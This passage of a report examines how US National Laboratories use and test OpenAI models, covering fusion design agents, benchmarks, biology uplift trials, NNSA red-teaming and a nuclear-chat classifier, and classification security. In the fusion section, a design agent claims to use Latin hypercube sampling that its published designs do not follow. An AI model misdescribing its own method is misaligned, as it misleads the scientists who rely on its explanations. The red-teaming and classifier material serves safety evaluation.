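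The laboratories' own articles offer some anecdotes. In the most enthusiastic article, from Pacific Northwest, the chemist Nancy Washton said that working with AI let her do "five times as much", but she was describing her work in general, not a measurement from the event. At Los Alamos, the mathematician Russell Bent asked a model to write code for optimising natural gas networks and found he could put the result straight into his existing program. His colleague Kipton Barros, a physicist, said that reliability "remains a concern" but was improving.

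The Brookhaven article is the most useful because Plata and Yazak let scientists describe what went wrong. Paul Baity wanted to add a new kind of particle to a physics simulation package. The model quickly wrote the files that define the particle but gave it the wrong spin. It also failed to identify which other files needed to change, so Baity had to point them out. After most of a day of fixing errors, he had a program that modelled the interactions he wanted. He concluded that for moderately complex code, instructing the model probably takes as long as writing the code yourself.

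Chuntian Cao, who works on trustworthy AI, tried to improve a simulation of how water scatters X-rays. The model gave standard values that matched the databases and explained the usual procedure, but it did not solve the new part of the problem, where there is little earlier research. Another participant, Kuan-Chieh Hsu, also did not achieve what he had planned, but he found the model very good at collecting and summarising information. Staff at the laboratory's microscopy centre asked about publications that the model had no information about.

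These accounts are fairly consistent with the ratings from November, when half the researchers called the solutions strong but only a fifth found them novel. In both cases the models did better on small, well-defined tasks than on the unsolved problem the scientist had brought. The articles come from press offices and quote a few dozen people at most, so they don't establish how common each experience was.

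### Designing fusion capsules

Research on inertial confinement fusion allows a more objective test, because a simulation's result doesn't depend on what the scientist thinks of the model. In this kind of fusion, lasers, or X-rays that the lasers produce, heat the outer layer of a small capsule of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The outer layer blasts away, and the recoil drives the rest inward. If the centre becomes hot and dense enough, the nuclei fuse and release particles that heat the fuel around them, and the reaction spreads. This is called ignition, and scientists have achieved it at Lawrence Livermore's National Ignition Facility. Experiments there are expensive and infrequent, so designers first test the thickness and material of each layer in simulations.

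One project in the 2024 Los Alamos study used o1-preview to design a fusion capsule. The researcher asked for a design, ran it in a simulation program named Helios, told the model how many neutrons the design had produced and asked for a better one. Each fusion reaction releases a neutron, so the count measures the yield. After about ten simulations, o1-preview had reached roughly 10<sup>16</sup> neutrons, which was short of the 10<sup>17</sup> the researcher had requested and not clearly better than the older GPT-4o's result. Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses past trials to choose the next one, had earlier achieved well over 10<sup>18</sup>, although with more trials.

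The researcher was nevertheless "very impressed", mainly by the model's reasoning, so the rating differed widely from the measured result. Some of that reasoning was also wrong. o1-preview recommended adding a heavy element to the outer layer, claiming that the extra X-rays would reduce early heating of the fuel. They would increase it, and fuel that heats up too early is harder to compress. The researcher warned that someone who knows more about AI than about physics could miss such subtle errors.

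The results improved when researchers connected the models directly to the simulation. *URSA* (2025) describes the research agent that Los Alamos later ran on Venado, and includes a test on a similar capsule with the same simulation program. OpenAI's o3-mini proposed a plan, and o1 then ran designs in Helios and was told ten times to find one with a higher yield. The combination found near-optimal designs faster and more reliably than Bayesian optimisation. The test introduced newer models, a better plan and the automatic connection all at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Helios is also one-dimensional, so it treats the capsule as a perfect sphere, whereas real capsules buckle and mix as they collapse.

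### A design assistant with several agents

In October 2025, researchers at Lawrence Livermore, with colleagues at Los Alamos and Sandia, published a more elaborate system. Shachar and colleagues gave different parts of the design work to separate AI agents, which exchange messages and may use only a limited set of tools. The system works in a loop:

1. A physicist types a goal in ordinary English, and a planning agent divides it into tasks.
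2. One agent edits the input files for the physics simulation. Another sends the jobs to the supercomputer, monitors them and can restart those that fail.
3. The system uses the results to train an emulator, a neural network that predicts the outcome of a simulation from the thicknesses of the capsule's layers. It needs about 3,000 simulations to learn from. After that it makes a prediction in about two microseconds, while the simulation takes about five minutes.
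4. A design agent studies plots from the emulator, works out which changes helped and proposes new designs. The loop then starts again.

In the demonstration, the agent varied five thicknesses and tested 20 designs per round on a pre-trained emulator. A design counted as igniting if its fuel passed a threshold that combines temperature and density. Only one of the first 20 ignited, and eight returned no usable values. The agent then tested small changes to the successful design along with some larger ones, and 15 of the next 20 ignited. In the ninth and last round, all 20 did. Areal density measures how much fuel surrounds the centre, and the best design compressed its fuel to about three times the areal density of the first design that ignited.

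These ignitions were simulated. Shachar and colleagues wrote that researchers would have to calibrate the system against experimental data and work out how uncertain its predictions are before using it to plan a real experiment. They also acknowledged that a conventional optimisation program would have solved this problem. In their view, the agent's advantage is flexibility, since a physicist can change the goal in plain English and read the agent's reasons for each step.

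The agent's reasons are not always accurate, however. It said it would use Latin hypercube sampling for its first round. This method divides the range of each thickness into 20 equal intervals, takes one value from each and shuffles the values, so that thick and thin layers occur in many combinations. The published designs do not follow this method. Two of the gas radii, 210 and 216 micrometres, are in the same interval, and all five layers grow thicker together in the first ten designs. The later rounds compensated for this, but anyone who relied on the agent's explanation would have thought the first search was more thorough than it was.

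The study is also only indirect evidence about OpenAI's models, because Shachar and colleagues did not name the model that ran the agents. They wrote that they used frontier reasoning models, and they cited OpenAI's technical report on o1.

### The Los Alamos fusion benchmark

*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion. The team came from Nvidia and Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory. Two fusion researchers independently checked each question and its answer. All but one of the questions required the model to write its own answer instead of choosing from a list.

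Each model tried every question three times, without internet access or a library of papers to search, much like o3 on Venado. Three language models then graded the anonymized answers on their method, units and assumptions as well as the final result. If at least two graders found a critical physics error, such as an incorrect equation, the answer could score at most 40 out of 100, even if its final number was right.

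GPT-5.4, the best OpenAI model in the test, came third.

| Type of question | Claude Sonnet 5 | Inkling Small | GPT-5.4 | Nemotron Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical calculation | 58.9 | 53.7 | 55.3 | 48.5 |
| Qualitative reasoning | 71.2 | 64.4 | 63.1 | 59.2 |
| Symbolic derivation | 74.0 | 74.6 | 67.2 | 61.2 |
| Writing the right equation | 73.0 | 72.5 | 67.8 | 64.9 |
| **All questions** | **69.2** | **65.9** | **63.2** | **58.3** |

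Every model did worst on numerical calculation. The graders found critical errors in 58 to 71 per cent of the numerical answers, depending on the model. The design assistant avoids this weakness by leaving the physics calculations to a simulation program and its emulator.

Giving GPT-5.4 access to scientific literature barely helped. Its score rose from 63.2 to 63.9 with one search system and to 64.5 with another, and both gains are small enough to be due to chance. A smaller model, Gemma 4, improved from 34.7 to more than 48. GPT-5.4's training had apparently already covered most of the useful information in the papers, and its errors came from using that information incorrectly.

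The team also trained an open-weight model on about 1.3 million scientific documents and a large set of practice questions. The resulting model, Prospero, scored 10.7 points higher than the original but remained far behind GPT-5.4, and it did worse than the original on 53 of the 250 questions. The comparison is discouraging for laboratories that hope to build their own specialised models, although Radha and colleagues expect such training to matter more in fields whose data are not public. They also found that limits on how much text commercial models could handle hindered work on a long, multi-step problem.

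The grading is a possible weakness. Two of the three graders, GPT-5.4 and Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra, were also among the models being graded. Hiding the names reduces the risk of favouritism, and all three graders put the same models in the top three places. The physicists agreed with all 30 of the judgements they checked, which is reassuring, but the graders made tens of thousands.

### How o3 compares with later models

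OpenAI tested o3 and GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, on the same questions. Winners and coaches of international science olympiads wrote one set of problems for *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), and researchers wrote another. The researchers' problems are pieces of real research in physics, chemistry and biology, and each should take a scientist at least three to five hours. A model solves one if it earns at least seven of ten points.

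GPT-5.2 solved 77 per cent of the olympiad problems but only 25 per cent of the research problems. o3 did worse on both sets, though OpenAI published o3's scores only in charts. More reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score on the research problems from 18 to 25 per cent, but o3 did slightly worse at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. Scientists with a difficult, open-ended problem may therefore gain little from letting o3 reason for longer.

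The benchmark probably understates how well OpenAI's models perform relative to those of other companies, because problems that OpenAI's internal models could already solve were thrown out or changed. An OpenAI model, GPT-5, also graded the answers. Nobody gave the problems to human scientists under the same conditions, so the 25 per cent score can't be compared with a physicist's or chemist's.

GPT-5.2 is no longer new. The Los Alamos team used GPT-5.4, and *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), an October study of chatbots' writing, included three versions of GPT-5.6. By November OpenAI was publishing physics results from its GPT-6 series. Venado probably still runs o3, in which case its users have a model several generations behind the one their colleagues can use online for unclassified work.

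Livermore scientist Brian Spears also co-wrote *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), the best-known collection of successes with a later model. About half of his 13 co-authors work or worked at OpenAI. The paper presents case studies in which GPT-5 contributed new steps to research, including four new results in mathematics that the human authors checked. Those results are sound evidence of what the model can do. But the authors chose the cases as examples of "fruitful collaboration", so the collection can't show how many similar attempts failed.

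### No measured results from Venado

None of these studies took place on the classified installation, and no measured result from it appears to be public. When Los Alamos National Laboratory announced in August 2025 that o3 was running, it described the system's purpose but not its performance. The laboratory's computing director later reported heavy demand for the model, but demand does not measure how often its answers are right. The figures for the Aires Tide test vehicle come closest to a result, but they combine the effects of AI and 3D printing.

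Secrecy keeps the laboratories from publishing the questions that weapons scientists ask, but they could still publish some measurements. For example, Los Alamos could test the copy of o3 on Venado with its 250 fusion questions, which it offers to other researchers on request, and publish the score.

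## How the laboratories test OpenAI's models for dangerous knowledge

Before it releases a major model, OpenAI tests whether the model could help someone make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. The company can't do all of this testing alone. The National Laboratories employ people who study such weapons and have the secure rooms and equipped laboratories that the work requires, so they can test OpenAI's models as well as use them. Los Alamos took on the role of tester in July 2024, half a year before the agreement about Venado.

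### What a company cannot test alone

Secrecy is the obstacle to testing models for knowledge of nuclear weapons. If a model describes a step in designing a warhead, an OpenAI employee without a clearance can't tell whether the description is right. A weapons scientist can, but confirming it to the company would give away a secret.

OpenAI tested whether o1 could help people with nuclear and radiological weapons, but it used no classified information. The *o1 system card* (2024), the safety report that accompanied the model, reports that nine specialists held 42 conversations in which they sought such help from a version that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. After second reviews of the most worrying conversations, they rated 32 as low risk and 10 as medium. OpenAI judged the risk from the released model, which does refuse such requests, to be low. That rating covers only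 unclassified information, and OpenAI wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with the US Department of Energy (DOE).

In biology much more of the knowledge is public, and the main obstacle for an amateur is practical skill. OpenAI asked 46 biology experts to compare o1's written answers with those of human specialists. The experts preferred the answers from a version of o1 without refusals 75 per cent of the time for accuracy, and 80 per cent of the time for how easy they were to carry out. OpenAI still concluded that o1 could not enable a non-expert to create a biological threat, because that takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

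To find out whether that is true, someone has to put beginners in a laboratory with a model and watch what they manage to do, because written answers aren't enough. Giving beginners a dangerous organism would be irresponsible, so the experiment needs a harmless task that requires similar skills. It also needs supervisors, an ethics board and instruments to check the results, all of which Los Alamos had.

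### From written questions to laboratory work

The study was designed to measure how much a model improves a person's performance at the laboratory bench, an improvement researchers call "uplift". Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) reported that in earlier written tests, GPT-4 had given people a "mild uplift" in finding information relevant to biological threats. OpenAI (2024) explained that it wanted to go beyond written tests because knowing that an experiment requires a certain measurement, or even writing down the steps, may be easy, but performing the measurement correctly on a real sample is much harder.

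OpenAI also wanted to test GPT-4o, a new kind of model that could take in images and speech. A beginner who did not know the name of a piece of equipment could point a camera at it and ask. OpenAI planned to study both experienced scientists and novices. Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) reported that the first experiment would involve people who might have no skill in molecular biology.

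Both organisations linked the project to an executive order by President Biden that gave DOE's laboratories a role in evaluating frontier models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the study continued.

Measuring uplift requires a control group, because a novice who succeeds with a chatbot might also have succeeded with a search engine. Researchers divide the participants at random, give everyone the same task and materials, and let only one group use the model. Both groups can use the internet, which is full of laboratory protocols and instructional videos. If the group with the model does better by more than chance would explain, the difference is the uplift.

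### What Los Alamos found

In December 2025, Los Alamos published the results of a pilot study with ten of its employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory, in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Five had o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Their task, a common exercise in teaching laboratories, was to get harmless bacteria to produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. It took three days, and anyone who failed could try again. Afterwards the laboratory checked the samples with a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass.

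| Result | Internet only | o1 and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Finished, and the instrument found proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The groups are so small that the apparently large effect in the first row could be due to chance. If o1 made no difference, and the same four people would have finished at the first attempt in either group, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to o1 about a quarter of the time. Of the 210 ways to choose four of the ten participants, 55 include at least three from the o1 group. For the last row, the same calculation gives exactly one half.

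The numbers are even harder to interpret because some successes were partly due to an expert who helped participants in both groups when they got stuck. The task was also too easy. Romero-Severson and colleagues wrote that almost nobody in the control group should be able to complete a good test, but most of their control group completed this one. They concluded that their results are "consistent with" uplift and that measuring it would take more participants.

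The observations are more informative than the scores. In early trials the volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with video and voice, as OpenAI had planned. They found it distracting, disliked its interruptions and mostly went back to reading text. It also repeatedly told them to press a red button that their machines didn't have. The researchers switched to o1, which largely solved the problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

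Romero-Severson and colleagues saw a possible safeguard in these failures. Beginners depend heavily on instructions for specific equipment, so a developer could train a model to withhold those instructions. That would also hinder students who need to learn the same equipment, and the pilot did not measure how much it would hinder either group.

The team also argued, more debatably, that people and circumstances vary too much for tests of statistical significance, and that uplift studies should instead record in detail where participants go wrong. This is good advice for designing safeguards. But a company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release without safeguards needs to know whether the model caused the improvement, and ten case histories can't establish that.

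Los Alamos National Laboratory had described the work more confidently before the paper appeared. In a July 2025 summary, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research*, it wrote that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". The summary did not include the number of participants or the control group's results.

Results from much of the original plan remain unpublished, including any for experienced scientists and any for GPT-4o beyond the remarks about voice and red buttons. The paper came out a year after the full release of o1, by which time OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledged that such studies are too slow to repeat for every model. They proposed running a few large studies to find exactly which steps a model helps with, then turning those steps into a test that developers can run on a computer.

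The question they studied is central to OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model as "High" risk in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then add stronger safeguards before release. The company first treated a model this way in July 2025, five months before the Los Alamos paper. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* mentions that decision and names Los Alamos as a biosecurity partner, but cites no result from the study.

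### A larger trial outside the laboratories

The best public evidence on the same question comes from a private laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over 39 four-hour sessions in eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together represent the skills needed for a complex virology procedure. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, the model on Venado, without the separate filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

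Access to the models made no significant difference to how many people completed a core set of three tasks, which was the main outcome measured. Four of the 77 people with the models completed the set (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to succeed. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The other measures mostly favoured the models. In growing cells, 69 per cent of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with the models also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.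 Hong and colleagues later analysed all the tasks together and estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean that the models hindered people, to 2.6.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with the models came to find them less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that they were missing something. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Similarly, a chatbot connected to a camera was little use at Los Alamos. Both results suggest that beginners learn these skills by watching someone else do them.

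The trial's biggest limitation is its date, because participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks and OpenAI has since released several stronger generations. Hong and colleagues also studied only novices, supplied the laboratory and materials, and split the work into separate tasks. They warned against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial is still far stronger evidence than the Los Alamos pilot, which had one-fifteenth as many participants.

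### Nuclear testing with Anthropic

In April 2024, NNSA specialists began "red-teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, trying to make it reveal information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. They worked in a Top Secret setting, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose what they found.

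Anthropic's partnership with NNSA and the National Laboratories survived the change of president, though Axios had wondered whether such partnerships would. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with them, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. The classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, separates conversations that may concern weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy.

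NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a level of classification that it could share with Anthropic, so the company could recognise a suspicious question without learning the secret answer. Anthropic could not share its customers' conversations, so it generated hundreds of artificial ones, and NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.

In that test the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous conversations and raised no false alarms, Anthropic wrote. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were right. These figures also reveal the make-up of the test. All the errors were missed dangerous conversations, so the dangerous share must have been:

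3.8% ÷ 5.2% = about 73%

Real traffic is very different, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot about building a nuclear weapon. If the test had 300 conversations, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless conversations could still make no mistakes on 80. Among a million real conversations about nuclear topics, the same rate would produce about 30,000 false alarms. Anthropic found false alarms when it began running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing events. They were cleared by a further step that reviews several flagged conversations together.

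Anthropic offered to share the method with other developers. It would work better in ChatGPT than on Venado, where a filter for questions about nuclear weapons would flag much of the users' ordinary work.

### Whether OpenAI has an equivalent

OpenAI does not appear to have announced a comparable test with NNSA. The o1 system card and the January 2025 announcement mentioned future work with DOE or its laboratories, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, still describes nuclear risk assessment as future work. In it, OpenAI wrote that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context" and that it would engage with "national security stakeholders" on how best to assess the risk.

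In the meantime the company had lowered the priority of nuclear testing. Its April 2025 framework divides dangers into "Tracked Categories", which OpenAI measures for every major release, and "Research Categories", which it is still learning to measure. Biological and chemical weapons are in the first group, and nuclear and radiological weapons are in the second. One condition for tracking a danger is that OpenAI can measure it. Secrecy about nuclear weapons makes this hard without outside help, so it also gives the company a reason to test less. OpenAI's better argument for its priorities is that building a bomb takes fissile material and specialised equipment, which no chatbot can supply.

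In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that the outside testers of o3, the model that went to Los Alamos, included the US and UK AI safety institutes and three private organisations. OpenAI did not name DOE or a National Laboratory in that answer, but it gave the private organisations as examples, so the list may not be complete.

A secret test may still exist. Anthropic's had been running for seven months before the public heard of it. Some OpenAI researchers have security clearances, and since August 2025 weapons scientists have been able to ask o3 any question on a classified network. They could learn a great deal about what the model knows through ordinary use, but that would not be a systematic test, and the copy on Venado may have different safeguards from the public version.

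### The laboratories as users and examiners

In its December 2025 post about the memorandum with DOE, OpenAI described the laboratories as users of its models, partners in the Genesis Mission and evaluators of biological risk. OpenAI's June 2026 plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, brings these roles closer together. It lists national laboratories among the institutions that will get access to the company's more powerful biology models and among those that can help validate the results.

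If a laboratory reported that a model was dangerous, OpenAI might delay or restrict a tool that the laboratory's own scientists want. This gives the laboratory a reason to understate the danger. Without falsifying anything, it could choose an easier test, word its conclusions gently or take its time over publication.

There is no evidence that Los Alamos did this for OpenAI's benefit, and in its July 2025 summary the laboratory erred in the opposite direction by overstating what the model had done for novices. Laboratories also have an interest in finding danger, because it brings them work. Los Alamos paid for the biology study from its own research fund. OpenAI contributed access to the models and technical advice from two employees, and Romero-Severson and colleagues disclosed both. They declared no other conflicts of interest and did not mention that their employer had been running o3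 on Venado for almost four months. This may not count as a conflict for the individual scientists, but it is relevant to judging the study's independence.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises a similar concentration of roles in the government's new classified tests of AI hacking skills, where the head of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Without an outside check, nobody can catch mistakes. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since they do not depend on developers' money. Los Alamos is a centre of that type, and its example suggests that financial independence from developers is not enough, because a laboratory can also depend on a developer's product. The four centres the paper names all work for the Defense Department, and none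 is a DOE laboratory.

Outsiders can't easily judge how serious the problem is because the government publishes little about its testing. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on a lawsuit over that lack of disclosure in September.

In biology, others also have the knowledge needed to test OpenAI's models, so the usual defence of the laboratories' double role, that only they have it, does not hold there. Hong and colleagues ran a much larger study without the laboratories. When the US AI Safety Institute tested o1, its biology experts came from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security, according to NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute. OpenAI used a start-up, Red Queen Bio, for a laboratory evaluation of GPT-5. These alternatives have ties of their own. The Frontier Model Forum,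 an industry body to which OpenAI belongs, helped fund the Hong trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. But in biology OpenAI can use several examiners with different ties, which is better than relying on one.

The defence is much stronger for nuclear weapons. Only people with access to the secret designs can say whether a model has come close to them, and nearly all of those people work for NNSA, its laboratories or a few other parts of the government. The best available protection is to separate the examiners from the users within that small group. NNSA already has some of this separation. Wendin Smith, the official who spoke for the Anthropic test, was responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, not warhead design. NNSA could also publish a verdict on each model, such as whether it gives meaningful help beyond public sources, without revealing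 the questions or answers. It has not published one for Claude or for any OpenAI model.

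## Security, secrecy and public oversight

Scientists at the laboratories use OpenAI's models in two settings. The copy of o3 on Venado runs on a classified network with no internet connection. Almost all other use goes through online accounts, gateways and cloud services, so security arguments about one setting often don't hold for the other.

### Theft

A developer spends a great deal of money and computing power to produce a model's weights. A thief who copies them gets the same model for the cost of the chips to run it and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot control how the thief uses it. This is why armed guards accompanied o3's weights to Los Alamos.

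Jacob Wentz, a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* that each new partnership between an AI company and a laboratory gives thieves another possible way in, and that some partners are easier to break into than others. People use unclassified computers around the classified networks to prepare data for AI training, run scientific models and work with other organisations. If a company and a laboratory share those computers, an intruder who came for the company's model could also find research related to nuclear weapons. Wentz cites Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that has harvested data with stolen API keys and compromised cloud accounts. An API key works like a password for programs, so whoever steals a researcher's key can pose as that researcher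 without breaking into a laboratory.

Little of this applies to Venado, because nobody can log in to it from the internet with a stolen key. The remaining dangers are people who already have access and things that staff carry in. Wentz wrote that closed networks "are not immune to cyberattacks" but gave no example. A cleared employee could copy files, or someone could tamper with software or weights before they reach the laboratory. Staff can compare digital fingerprints to confirm that a file is identical to the one OpenAI sent, but this would not reveal a change made inside OpenAI. An altered model could not send secrets out without an outside connection, but it could put errors into the code it writes. A general audit of information technology by DOE's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, called for better protection against compromised suppliers (*Improvements Needed to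 Address the Department of Energy's Exposure to Information Technology*, 2026).

o3 is also a less attractive target than it was on delivery, because stronger models have overtaken it. A foreign intelligence service would now probably learn more from the questions that weapons scientists type than from the weights of the model that answers them.

However, classified systems are becoming less isolated. NNSA and Amazon Web Services have set up a cloud for Secret/Restricted Data that will connect laboratories, production plants and other sites, and will host NNSA's first work for the Genesis Mission. NNSA wrote that the cloud maintains the boundaries its work depends on, but a disloyal employee on a network that joins many sites could do more damage than one with access to a single machine.

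### When spying looks like an attack

Wentz also worried about how the United States would react to a break-in. Suppose hackers working for a foreign government enter a shared research system to copy a commercial model. The defenders find them close to data about nuclear weapons and can't tell what they came for. Commercial theft might bring a modest response or none, partly because it is hard to prove who did it. But officials who think the hackers were scouting nuclear systems could retaliate much harder and with less hesitation. Wentz saw an advantage in this too, since fear of such a reaction may deter foreign governments from targeting the laboratories.

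These two effects are hard to reconcile, because the threat of retaliation deters hackers only if they know that a system is connected with nuclear work, and a misunderstanding is most likely when they don't know. The argument also rests only on plausibility, since CSIS cites no case of anyone misreading commercial spying this way.

It applies mainly to shared unclassified systems. An intruder on Venado's network would have breached a computer system used for nuclear weapons work, whatever their motive, and officials would be right to treat the intrusion as serious.

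### DOE's unclassified defences

The inspector general's reports support the worry about weak points of entry. In March 2026 the DOE Office of Inspector General (2026) reported 33 cybersecurity findings at DOE sites and programmes, 13 of them repeated from earlier years. Some of the findings involved people who had access to systems they did not need. According to MeriTalk, another review found that 82 of 101 systems at four sites still followed an outdated version of the federal security standard.

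Part of the explanation is how DOE runs its laboratories. More than 90 per cent of its money goes to contractors, and its rules let each site adapt security controls to local needs. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025), some sites take cybersecurity direction from the federal office that oversees them but not from the department's chief information officer. Some have resisted that officer's efforts as "unfunded mandates". The systems that a researcher's stolen key opens may therefore be better guarded at some laboratories than at others.

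The accounting firm KPMG, working for DOE's inspector general, audited the department's management of cybersecurity and found that it had no complete inventory of its information systems. DOE agreed with all 11 of KPMG's recommendations and has started an office to collect security data from the whole department. The public can read only a summary of the audit, DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), because the full text contains controlled information. The public findings concern DOE's systems generally and do not show a weakness in any particular AI service.

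Wentz's main remedy was to build security into the American Science Cloud, a shared platform for scientific data that was then only a proposal. He wanted its operators to verify the identity of everyone who joins and to keep the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. He also asked Congress to renew a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about attacks. He asked the government to treat AI companies as critical infrastructure so that they receive its warnings.

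### How harmless facts add up to a secret

Nuclear weapons information starts out secret by law, unlike the many US government secrets that an official chose to classify under a presidential order. The Atomic Energy Act calls this information Restricted Data. The term covers "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing plutonium and enriched uranium and using them for energy, unless the government has released it. Under eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the online text of DOE's classification rule, new information that fits the definition counts as classified until DOE's director of classification decides whether it should be. Restricted Data has no automatic release date.

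DOE presumes that basic physics and chemistry are unclassified, along with most properties of plutonium at ordinary temperature and pressure. It presumes that the properties of materials in a nuclear explosion are classified if they are useful mainly for weapons. The rule does not mention AI, but it covers information from any source. If o3 produced a new and workable detail of a warhead, that detail would be presumed classified as soon as o3 produced it.

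Information can also become secret through combination, and the rule distinguishes two ways:

- **Association:** a few different facts, each unclassified, make a classified statement when someone puts them together. To take an invented example, people may know that a plant stores a certain metal and that it makes a certain part, while the fact that the part contains the metal is secret.
- **Compilation:** a large number of similar items gain enough value from their selection, arrangement or completeness to need protection. One maintenance record might reveal nothing, but a thousand of them, sorted by weapon type, might show which parts fail.

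A summary of many records can be more sensitive than any one of them. Until recently, the effort of compiling one gave some protection, because few people have time to read a thousand records looking for a pattern. A language model connected to a search tool can collect and compare them in minutes. A user who only wanted a summary may not notice that the result is more sensitive than its sources, and the model may not flag it.

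Combining information can raise its classification on any network. In an unclassified service such as Argonne's Argo, a model's answer could be classified even though the system has no authority to hold it. On a classified network, combining Secret records can produce a Top Secret one, but NNSA's new cloud is approved only for Secret. Laboratory leaders checked the conversations collected from the AI Jam for this problem before any company received them.

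### Limits on what each user may see

Federal regulations in the eCFR require people with a clearance to also have a "need-to-know", meaning that their work must depend on the information. An engineer who designs a casing, for example, has no general right to read about the pit inside it. A model that could search every record on the network and answer anyone would remove this limit, even if nobody had decided to remove it.

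The usual safeguard is to filter the records before the model sees them. When an engineer asks a question, the search tool looks only through documents the engineer is allowed to open, and passes what it finds to the model. The model then can't reveal the other documents, however someone phrases the question. Instructing the model to withhold information from certain users would be a much weaker safeguard, because people regularly get language models to ignore their instructions.

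Filtering works only if the records have accurate labels. DOE's rule allows but does not require each paragraph of a document with Restricted Data to have its own classification marking, so many old weapons reports probably have one label for the whole document. A tool that extracts a paragraph from such a report must treat it as classified at the level of the report's most secret page. The inspector general wrote in December 2025 that DOE needed a catalogue of its data and shared standards for describing it. In spring 2026, KPMG found that the department had still not fully carried out a data strategy.

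Once a model has been trained on the records, nobody can filter them by user, because what the model learned is spread through its weights. o3 appears not to have been trained on them. Los Alamos wants to build models from its own experimental data, including data from weapons tests. It would then have to restrict the whole model to people entitled to see everything in it, or train separate models for people with different access.

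DOE's rule also covers the model's output. Output from a classified system may stay with the group that produced it as a "working paper", marked at the highest classification level it might contain. A person trained as a classifier has to review it before it leaves the group, when the group has kept it for more than 180 days, or when someone files it permanently. A scientist can therefore use o3 without having each answer reviewed, but if Los Alamos keeps the conversations for more than 180 days, the rule seems to require that someone review all of them.

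Cleared scientists may not confirm or expand on possible nuclear secrets in published material, which also limits how they can use ChatGPT on the open internet. Correcting a public chatbot's mistake about a warhead could break this rule, because the correction shows which version is true.

These are general rules, and neither DOE nor NNSA appears to have published one on what information a language model may combine and for whom. The inspector general recommended in December 2025 that DOE set up a "comprehensive governance framework" for new technologies such as AI, and a DOE official replied that the department was developing a strategy that would cover security. After the Genesis Mission began, NNSA announced that it had also asked model developers and cloud companies for ideas about running AI on classified systems and managing the data it uses. Detailed rules may exist but be classified.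 The laboratories would have good reasons not to publish the technical settings, but a general statement that o3 searches only what its user is allowed to read would reveal nothing sensitive.

The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) added expiry dates to many of the department's regulations, including the classification rule. That rule will lapse in July 2031 unless the department extends it, according to PolicyRisk's *DOE Rules Will Self-Destruct Unless Renewed Every Five Years*. If it lapsed, the Atomic Energy Act would still make nuclear weapons data secret, but the rule's instructions on combination and review would be gone.

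### A copy that ages or a service that can stop

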